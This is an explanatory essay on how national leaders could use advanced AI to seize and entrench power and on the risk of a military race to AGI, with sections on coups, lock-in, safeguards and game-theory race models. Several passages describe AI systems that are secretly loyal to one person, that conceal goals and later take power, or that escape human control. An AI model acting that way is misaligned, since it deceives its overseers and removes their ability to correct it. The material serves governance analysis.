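# Control of advanced AI by a few national leaders and the risk of a military race to AGI

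## The two risks and the terms used to discuss them

Governments may one day control AI systems that match or exceed human ability at most mental work. Researchers in international relations and AI governance worry about two risks. The first is that a few heads of state gain control of such systems and use them to entrench themselves in office. The second is that states race to build the systems for military power, and that a state which fears losing the race goes to war to stop its rival. Most of this research focuses on the United States and China because they lead AI development.

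Both worries predate the technology. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper mainly about molecular manufacturing that also contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He meant a system that could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He predicted that rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to start their military build-up first. He also noted that the people such systems would replace get tired, slack off, and resist being herded into senseless wars, while a fully automated war machine "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance".

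### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term in 2001, unaware that Gubrud had already used it in a paper. Writers have since set different thresholds for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for this by dividing human cognition into ten equally weighted components. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers on the competition between states, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller also requires that AGI be able to improve itself.

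When executives announce that AGI has arrived, it's hard to know what they mean. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and both OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said that AGI was here. The AGI Society objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Musser found in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. For a head of state, the label matters less than whether a system can do the work of the analysts, engineers, officers and police on whom the state now depends.

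Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research would help build better successors, which would do the research even better. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion, and they disagree about whether it would happen. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whatever their abilities.

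A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in 2014, used it to mean an advantage that allows complete world domination. The United States did not have such an advantage in 1945, although it was the only nuclear power. It did not impose its will on the Soviet Union, and it lost its monopoly by 1949, when the Soviet Union had a bomb too.

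Lock-in is when a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, make it one of three conditions for the worst outcome: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest it. Past regimes were rarely so secure, and *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains how AI could remove the usual ways they ended. Strikes have no force if machines do the work. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

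An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side responds to the other's gains. People use "race" more loosely when discussing AI, often to mean commercial competition, and the contributors to Kreps and colleagues do not share a single definition. Companies competing to reach the market first are not in an arms race, though they may be building technology that an arms race would require.

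Arms races can start between states that only want to be safe. Robert Jervis's classic account, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, explains that the steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make others less secure. They respond, and the first state then feels less safe than before. As *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the argument, states with compatible goals can end up at war this way. Jervis thought cooperation was more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. A technology that promised a decisive strategic advantage would make both the loss and the gain large. AI is also hard to monitor, because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe in Kreps and colleagues, and an outsider can't easily tell which one a rival is working on.

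A first strike can be preemptive or preventive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example, although some scholars doubt that it qualifies. A state starts a preventive war to stop a later, unfavourable shift in power, because fighting now looks better than fighting later. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits that description, because its stated purpose was to keep Iraq from becoming a graver threat and no Iraqi attack was near. The US government still called it preemptive, which has confused the use of the two terms. An attack on a rival's unfinished AGI would be preventive.

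### The argument, step by step

The case for taking both risks seriously runs roughly as follows.

1. AGI may give great power to the state that commands it. No state has had it, so the evidence is indirect: arguments about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and the history of the American nuclear monopoly.
2. AGI depends on scarce inputs, namely chips, data centres and model weights, and whoever controls the inputs controls the AI. Market shares and the ownership of frontier AI in the United States and China bear on this.
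3. States may take that control from the companies that now have it. The evidence is in the two governments' legal powers and recent conduct.
4. A leader who holds such AI needs fewer people's consent to rule. Statistics on personal rule, the record of who could order the use of nuclear weapons, and arguments about AI-enabled coups (illegitimate seizures of power in which AI replaces many accomplices) all bear on this.
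5. Rivals who foresee all this may race to get there first, or strike. Game-theory models, Cold War history, statistics on arms races and on attacks against weapons programmes, war games, surveys and the present conduct of the United States and China supply the evidence.

Chips are the easiest of the inputs to control, because so few firms make or own them. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that can give orders to a few firms can therefore strongly influence who builds and runs the largest models. Control is also easier because chips are physical objects. Factories for them take years to build, customs officers can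 stop a shipment, and a large data centre is hard to hide.

The same properties make the hardware a target. Mueller lists chip foundries, data centres and electricity supply among the things a preventive attack might hit. Taiwan is a separate danger because China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis there ends in war.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, stored as a large computer file. Producing the file takes an enormous investment, but copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and can also retrain it to stop refusing requests or to serve someone else. A leader who takes custody of the weights, or a spy who steals them, gets the finished product without having built anything. Custody is most valuable while no one else has the weights. Once a developer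 has published them or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall them.

Control of the inputs may not last. Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, and they note that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any national lead. This weakens the second step but doesn't remove it, because a few years of exclusive control could be enough for a leader to change the rules at home.

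Control of AI might let a leader rule without consent because AI could replace the people rulers have depended on until now. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have needed a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might challenge the leader or stage a coup. The state has also needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. 80,000 Hours uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak, to show how many people a large undertaking has had to win over, or at least not repel. An AI workforce would need no persuading, provided that it obeyed. But a would-be dictator who suspected that the AI had goals of its own might hesitate to rely on it, which 80,000 Hours counts among the reasons why power might stay dispersed.

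Some of these steps could hold even if others failed. Ruling one's own country takes much less than dominating the world, so AI that could never find an enemy's submarines might still replace most of a security service. The risk at home could therefore remain even if AGI gave no state a decisive strategic advantage. The risk of war depends on what leaders believe. Mueller stresses that their expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. A government could attack because it feared a capability that its rival was nowhere near having.

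### How the risks feed each other, and how they pull apart

A race gives a leader a good excuse for central control. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company automates AI research in 2029 and Chinese competitors follow within months. The US government responds by consolidating all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. This happens without a coup, but by 2035 a few of the executives are strong enough to seize the council and dictate terms to other nations, and most of the public has accepted that beating China is what matters. A fictional scenario can't show that these events are likely, but this one illustrates how each decision could seem reasonable to the people making it.

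Central control, in turn, alarms rivals. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might currently doubt that Washington could effectively control and use AGI built by a private laboratory. A federal takeover would remove that doubt. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing towards superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

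Yet reducing one risk can make the other worse. If a single project absorbed or outran all its competitors, the race would end and the developer would no longer be under competitive pressure to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours accepts that the risk of great-power war would fall away if one country held all the power. But no outside force could then check the sole holder of AGI, and the contest to become that holder could be savage, since everyone would know the consequences of losing. If several states had AGI, they might restrain one another abroad, but the arms race would continue and each leader would still be free to act without restraint at home.

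### The main positions

Some writers think the danger is losing to an autocracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China, as Rendall and colleagues recount. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and thought a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Much then depends on whether American institutions would restrain an American president who had superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home too. They add that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead.

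They themselves see racing as the danger. A country that races may lose, provoke a war that turns nuclear, or cut so many corners that its AI escapes human control, in which case being ahead would hardly matter. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, says that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Sarah Kreps instead sees the danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when each side has to guess at the other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. It's not obvious that a race could be both faster and more transparent, since competitors would gain so much by hiding their results.

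Stead and Hobbs, like 80,000 Hours, consider concentrated control dangerous whoever wins the race to AGI. Even if a democracy gets there first, the danger remains if a small group inside it can then do without everyone else. 80,000 Hours relies partly on the intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong, and partly on history, such as the Khmer Rouge's murder of a quarter of all Cambodians. It also concedes that more government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

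Some people expect AGI's effects to be too slow or too diffuse to bring about these outcomes. The political scientist James Fearon makes the military case for this view in Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI can't turn a clever idea into a working weapon by thinking alone, because physics, engineering, production and training still constrain the process. A state with well-designed nuclear forces could still threaten to use them in response to invasion or coercion, so a rival couldn't take it over even with better weapons or a bigger economy. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who might use AGI to make deadly pathogens. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Fearon's argument is strongest for relations between states with secure nuclear arsenals. It offers less reassurance to countries without such weapons,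 and none to citizens whose own head of state controls the AI.

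## How a national leader could use AI to seize and keep power

### Why rulers need other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate, and such refusals have stopped people from taking power by force. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants would not work for him, workers went on a general strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators still got inside and voted to lift the decree, and Yoon gave way within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it credited the vote partly to protesters, and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

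Refusing is easier when people expect others to refuse too. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers dread fighting their own side, so they back whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they tell a meeting of generals that everyone has agreed to the coup and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can beat the rest this way if the rest don't know how many of them are opposed. Keeping power is harder, and Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent had spread through so much of society.

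Military coups are rare in established democracies, although Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a count of over 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. An elected leader who wants to rule unchecked is more likely to try an executive coup, which means dismantling the checks from inside the system. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then changes the law to move power into the executive. Venezuela went from a decades-old democracy to an authoritarian state in this way, and Davidson names Hungary as a more recent case of the same erosion. The leader needs many helpers and has to hold them together with some plausible ideology. Davidson thinks this need for an ideology rules out the most brazen moves.

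Rulers also depend on the public for money. Governments that live off oil or minerals tend to be less accountable than those that live off taxes, a pattern known as the resource curse. Forethought suggests that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect, because a leader could fund the state without caring whether citizens prospered. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a related argument that factory work made democracy more likely, because industrial workers can mobilise in large numbers and are hard to suppress. If both arguments are right, a ruler who needs neither people's labour nor their taxes would have less reason to share power.

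### What AI would change

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion, public administration and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they thought this could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They estimate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one company could run between one and ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, their argument would still hold, because a few million obedient workers could staff most governments.

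For a head of state, the most important change is that AI workers could be loyal to one person. This could happen without anyone planning a dictatorship. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, so requiring military robots to obey presidential orders would sound reasonable. Developers would probably train the robots to obey the law as well, but someone would have to decide which comes first when orders and laws conflict. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to let a machine settle such questions. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for legality. If those operators were removed and nothing else changed, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. In a war scare, a government might deploy the robots before anyone had solved this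 problem.

Davidson says in the AXRP interview that having the flaw in 10% of an army's machines would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis. A cautious designer might choose that inaction for a machine that can't determine who is legally in charge.

AI systems might also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve an institution, though Forethought thinks company executives are better placed than heads of state to arrange this.

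The remaining change is that Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI. This matters because a leader's opponents could use equally good AI to see what was coming and organise against it. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer companies able to train frontier models, and a company whose AI can do AI research may pull away from the others. Inside the leading project, AI may replace the employees who now use the best models, while a head of state may demand unrestricted use of them on security grounds. The leader would then have AI systems that could do the work of superb lawyers, strategists and campaign managers, and that would not resign or talk to the press.

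Forethought concedes that nobody knows how far AI will surpass people at persuasion and political strategy. Politics gives slow and ambiguous feedback, so AI may improve less at it than at hacking or weapons design, where tests quickly show whether something works. The argument about loyal workers holds as long as AI can do an official's or a soldier's job adequately and does what it is told, even if it isn't superhuman at politics.

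### From emergency powers to unchecked rule

Forethought illustrates the danger with short fictional scenarios. Together, they describe a path that an elected head of state could follow, and readers can ask who could still refuse at each stage.

Suppose tension with a foreign rival is rising. The head of state invokes emergency powers and puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, to keep it away from enemies and terrorists. Almost everyone can still refuse to cooperate. Legislators can withhold funding, and judges can strike down the order. The companies' engineers can quit, which would set the agency back because it still needs them.

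The leader then gets personal access to the agency's best models and uses them for legal analysis and election campaigns. The ruling party wins large majorities. Agency staff know about this and could tell the legislature or a newspaper. Voters could still remove the government, but they would hear far better messages from the ruling party than from its opponents.

With its majority secure, the government installs AI systems throughout the ministries and has them put the leader's directives first, with minimal checks on legality. Officials protest and some resign. Mass resignations would normally paralyse a state, but here AI fills the vacancies. Refusal now matters most among the judges who must rule on the automation and the staff of bodies that check the executive, such as the electoral commission. In Forethought's scenario, the judges give way under pressure. Cheap AI labour then lets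 the government watch the population and prosecute its opponents for offences it ignores in everyone else.

The leader then orders a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure and blames a foreign power to justify extending the emergency. Intelligence analysts could expose the lie, if people still do that job, and legislators could refuse to grant the new powers.

Finally, the leader dissolves the legislature. If the soldiers and police outside the building are human, they may hesitate, as they did in Seoul. If robots have replaced enough of them, only the public can still refuse to cooperate, and strikes achieve little once AI does the work. Forethought thinks that a leader with enough influence over public opinion might succeed even without an automated army. That scenario is less convincing because it depends much more on superhuman persuasion.

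This path works only if every stage succeeds, and a fictional scenario can't show how likely that is. The scenario does illustrate that people have the most power to refuse at the start, when each measure still looks like sensible crisis policy. By the time the leader's aims are obvious, refusing may no longer accomplish much. The leader may not have had those aims at the start, either. Forethought suspects that many people would seize power only if they happened to be in a position to do so.

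### How a regime could become permanent

A leader who got this far would still grow old, but Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could freeze a society in place for billions of years. The claim was part of his case that this century might be the most important in history, and he called it a weak point of that case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He thought his discussion of it was hand-wavy, and his closest thing to technical support was a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, works the idea out at length.

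AGI could help a regime preserve its goals. A written constitution can last for centuries, but each generation reads it differently. A regime with AGI could instead store an AI system that understood in detail what the founders wanted, and consult it whenever a new question came up. Computers can copy digital files exactly, so with error correction and copies in many places, the stored system could remain unchanged for a million years.

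The regime would also have to enforce its goals. Human officials and soldiers come to want other things, and sooner or later some rebel. AGI systems could do their work instead, but the systems' goals might also change as they learned from experience. The regime could deal with this by having many systems check one another, comparing them with the stored original, and replacing any that had changed.

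A regime built like this would have no succession crisis when its founder died. Its stored goals and its enforcers would not age, so it would change only in ways the founder had wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely.

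A single country's leader would not meet the condition about the world's powers, and other states with better weapons or faster-growing economies could still bring the regime down. A regime that forbade change might be especially vulnerable to neighbours that allowed it. A catastrophe could destroy every copy of the stored system, though a local one would be little threat if the regime had spread its copies widely enough. The founders could also decide to let later generations choose differently.

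This scheme also assumes that developers can give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. If they got the goals slightly wrong, the system would preserve that mistake too. But a regime that outlived its founder by a century, rather than lasting a million years, would be bad enough, and it would require much less from the technology.

### A state too strong or too weak

AI could also weaken governments. Bullock and colleagues build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly equal in power. A state that is too strong crushes society, while one that is too weak can't keep order or protect rights. Both sides keep trying to expand their power, so staying in the corridor takes constant adjustment, and a new technology can push a country out of it.

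AI could make the state too strong by letting it enforce every law fully. Many laws are tolerable only because they aren't fully enforced. For example, drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, but police usually let it go. Tesla's self-driving software had a feature that did the same, and in 2022 the company recalled the software because of it, under pressure from the American road-safety regulator. Self-driving software makes every rolling stop visible to regulators, so they can insist on perfect compliance. Few people would accept being policed this way themselves. If AI watched everyone's conduct this closely, nearly everyone would be guilty of something, and a leader could choose whom to punish.

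AI in private hands could make society harder to govern. Bullock and colleagues expect people to use it to build financial structures and false identities that officials can't see through. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government could follow. Organisations run largely by AI might also outperform public agencies by so much that citizens no longer thought the state worth obeying. Digital money has already both helped and hindered governments, as electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries like India while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options.

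The framework can't predict which way a given country will go, so it's more useful as a warning about remedies. Weakening the state to prevent a dictatorship could leave it unable to stop private groups with dangerous AI. The resulting disorder would give a leader a strong argument for emergency powers, the first step toward unchecked rule.

### Objections

AI capabilities may spread too fast for any leader to monopolise them. If competitors match the best model within months, exclusive access won't last long enough to matter. Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research, and that a government monopoly could stretch the lead to years. Even with a copy of the president's model, an opposition party wouldn't have the president's data centres or the army. The objection therefore weakens the argument about exclusive access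 much more than the argument about loyal workers.

Governments are also slow to adopt technology. Bullock and colleagues describe a system that identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for handling such cases. A state with problems like these may take a long time to automate its army. The obstacles are weaker where a foreign rival is also automating, or where a leader wants AI systems for their obedience rather than their efficiency. Slow adoption would therefore probably delay a leader's use of AI to seize power, but not necessarily prevent it.

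Courts, legislatures and companies might resist, and could use their own AI to scrutinise the executive. Davidson notes that the checks on Venezuela's future autocrat were once strong enough to put him in jail. But courts depend on officials and soldiers to carry out their rulings, and AI might replace those people. Rival institutions are therefore strongest early on, while the government still needs human cooperation.

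80,000 Hours suggests that distrust of AI might also deter a would-be dictator. But Forethought thinks that if an AI system concealed goals of its own, the coup might succeed and the AI might later take power for itself. Unreliable AI therefore protects against a coup only when the leader can see that it is unreliable, and a leader in a hurry may not check carefully.

A more surprising objection accepts that one person might gain complete control but denies that this would be so terrible. Past tyrants feared enemies, fought over limited wealth and had subordinates who lied to them. In 1959, for example, a Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that output suffered for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems. The AI would give honest advice, and making everyone rich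 would cost the ruler almost nothing. According to this argument, most people are kind when it takes little sacrifice, and a secure ruler would have centuries to become wiser. Giving many people AI that can invent weapons might be worse, since the most vicious of them could strike first.

Insecurity and ignorance explain much of what dictators have done, but it's much less clear that removing them would be enough to make a dictator rule well. A contest for absolute power favours ruthless people, and the winner could order the AI to flatter them or never ask it a hard moral question. A ruler could also be generous to their subjects without letting them decide how to live. Nobody has ever held power of this kind, so optimists and pessimists are both extrapolating from psychology and from rulers in very different circumstances. If the optimists turned out to be wrong, there would be no way to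 remove the ruler.

### One project or several

Some people have serious reasons for wanting to merge Western AGI development into a single project, even though this would complete the first stage of the path described above. A merger would ease the competitive pressure to neglect safety. It would also pool the companies' chips, which might lengthen the American lead over China and give the project time to slow down when its AI became dangerous. Government security might make the model weights harder to steal.

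Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds most of these benefits uncertain. China might respond by centralising its own work, trying harder to steal the model weights or blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If its purpose was to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to pause, however large their lead. Regulation could restrain racing between separate companies, and those companies have some incentive to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

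The effect on power is easier to predict. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and the project would have little commercial reason to offer its best models to the public. It would also be much closer to the government, because it would have only one president to work with. The designers could add checks, such as letting several companies sell access to the models or banning the project from political lobbying. But the project could drop a rule requiring it to share its technology once it was powerful enough, whereas a company has to sell something to survive. Forethought's very tentative best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good.

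Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first AGI project set off a large intelligence explosion and gained a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever ran the project would then be a world government in practice. That might be the chief executive of a private company or, in a national project, one head of state. An international project would spread control over several governments. A coalition of democracies would be safer, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

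The proposal leaves out autocracies, partly for practical reasons. The United States would be very unlikely to give up so much power to a global democracy. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of people also thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would renegotiate it after a set number of years. Excluded countries would need a share of the benefits and credible promises that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model weights or attack the project. A companion note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty.

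The note warning against centralisation and the note designing a central project concern different situations. If AI progress is gradual, several companies can keep one another in check, and merging them removes that check. If it is explosive, one project may end up far ahead however many there were at the start, and who governs that project then matters most. Nobody knows which to expect. A further weakness of the coalition is that a government hosting its data centres might send in troops to seize them, however the coalition's votes were weighted.

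### Safeguards and their weak points

Governments could adopt rules now for how they will use AI. Forethought recommends that AI systems in government follow the law and serve no party's interests, and that no one person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, a government could require several officers to approve any order to a large group of armed robots, or let only human forces deal with unrest at home. Such rules are hard to interpret when the law is unclear. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, that person gains enormous power. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage the coup. AI trained to accept every ruling would obey a supreme court that declared itself the government, whereas soldiers would ignore it. If the AI uses its own judgement, a clever lawyer may persuade it. Forethought can only recommend testing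 the rules against a huge number of strange cases before relying on them.

Buying military AI from several suppliers would prevent one compromised supplier from controlling the whole force, but only if the suppliers are independent. If they all used the same company's AI to design their products, the products could share that AI's flaws. Even with several suppliers, a minority of the machines could still carry out a coup. By Davidson's reasoning, a single supplier that provided a tenth of the robots might have enough if the other robots did nothing.

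Independent auditors could examine models for hidden loyalties before a government deployed them. They would need access to the models' internal workings and training data, which companies may not want to give. They would also need AI nearly as good as the developer's. If a single national project were far ahead of everyone else, it might be the only organization able to audit its own models.

Sharing access would let legislators, opposition parties and outside experts use the same quality of AI as the head of state. This is fairly safe for political advice and legal analysis, but much less safe for hacking or weapons design, where each additional user increases the risk of misuse. As a compromise, Forethought proposes letting those who defend critical systems use the best hacking models first, and having several government bodies oversee military models. Anthropic did something similar in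 2026 when it withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public but gave access to selected organisations, including Apple and JP Morgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defences. That may well have been prudent, but it meant that one company chose which organisations to protect.

A determined leader could try to remove any of these safeguards, but Forethought argues that some of them can't be changed without other people's consent. For instance, a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, though it can pressure the supplier or find another. It is also harder to justify scrapping safeguards that take little time and money. Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to such limits now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power later. That hope is more realistic for legislators, generals and company executives than for a sitting president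 who expects to be in office when the technology arrives.

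## Game-theory models of a race to AGI

A leader who accepted strict limits on the use of AI at home might still refuse to slow its development, for fear that a rival would carry on. Researchers use game theory to study this kind of problem. They list the players and their options, assign a number to how much each player values each outcome, and look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would do better by changing only its own choice. A game may have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will choose.

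A formal model can show what follows from its assumptions. If someone argues that no sane government would race towards a catastrophe, a model can show what else must be true for that argument to work. It can't show that American or Chinese leaders have the preferences the modeller gave them. Nobody has measured the quantities in the models below, so the numbers in the examples only illustrate the reasoning.

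### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

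The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and between 0 and 1 if a rival builds safe AI. That last payoff falls as enmity rises, which is the paper's term for how much the teams dislike losing to each other. When enmity is 1, losing to a rival that builds safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

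The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2. In that range, the gap in capability between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
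| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, but the added risk of causing a disaster matters only if it does win. If the teams are equal, each wins half the time in a race of two but only a fifth of the time in a race of five, so the added risk deters it less. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

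Knowing how capable the teams are can make a race more dangerous, because teams can then judge when skimping on safety would help them win. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether taking a risk would make any difference. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes, because real research involves luck. It adds a parameter for how decisive a lead is. When decisiveness is 1, a state whose score is half a point higher wins 62% of the time. At 10, the same lead wins more than 99% of the time. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive, because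 a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

This changes the result about knowledge. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is above 6, where a half-point lead wins about 95% of the time. So inspections that reveal each side's progress could make a race safer while nobody is sure how to build AGI, but more dangerous once that is clear.

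They use two historical cases to illustrate the dangers of a close race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite programme. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival rushed to match it. Both cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because each has other plausible explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, could hardly have built a bomb quickly even if they had known about the programme.

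In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They find that the most reckless competitor may be a capable state somewhat behind a bitter enemy. A state much further behind has little hope of winning, so it has less reason to gamble. They also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the overall risk, because states respond by using more dangerous versions of it.

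### When restraint becomes possible

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single choice made by each of two countries. Each develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster pace that gives less priority to safety. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI first, so restraint means developing it more carefully rather than stopping.

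The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Suppose A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2. (Abraham and colleagues assume B is above zero, but zero simplifies the arithmetic.) Each country's expected payoff is then as follows.

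| What the country does | Formula | If c = 2 | If c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates while its rival doesn't | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6 | 4 |
| Keeps to the baseline, as does its rival | 0.5A + 0.5B | 5 | 5 |
| Accelerates, as does its rival | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 0 | −2 |

When c is 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival keeps to the baseline, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 3, although both would get 5 if they kept to the baseline.

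When c is 4, accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline brings only 4, so a country that expects its rival to keep to the baseline does better to do the same. Both countries keeping to the baseline is now an equilibrium. Both accelerating is still an equilibrium too, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 1 if it also accelerates and −2 if it keeps to the baseline. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

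The expected gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 3 in this example. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, the loss from the danger, and in a coordination game if it is less than c.

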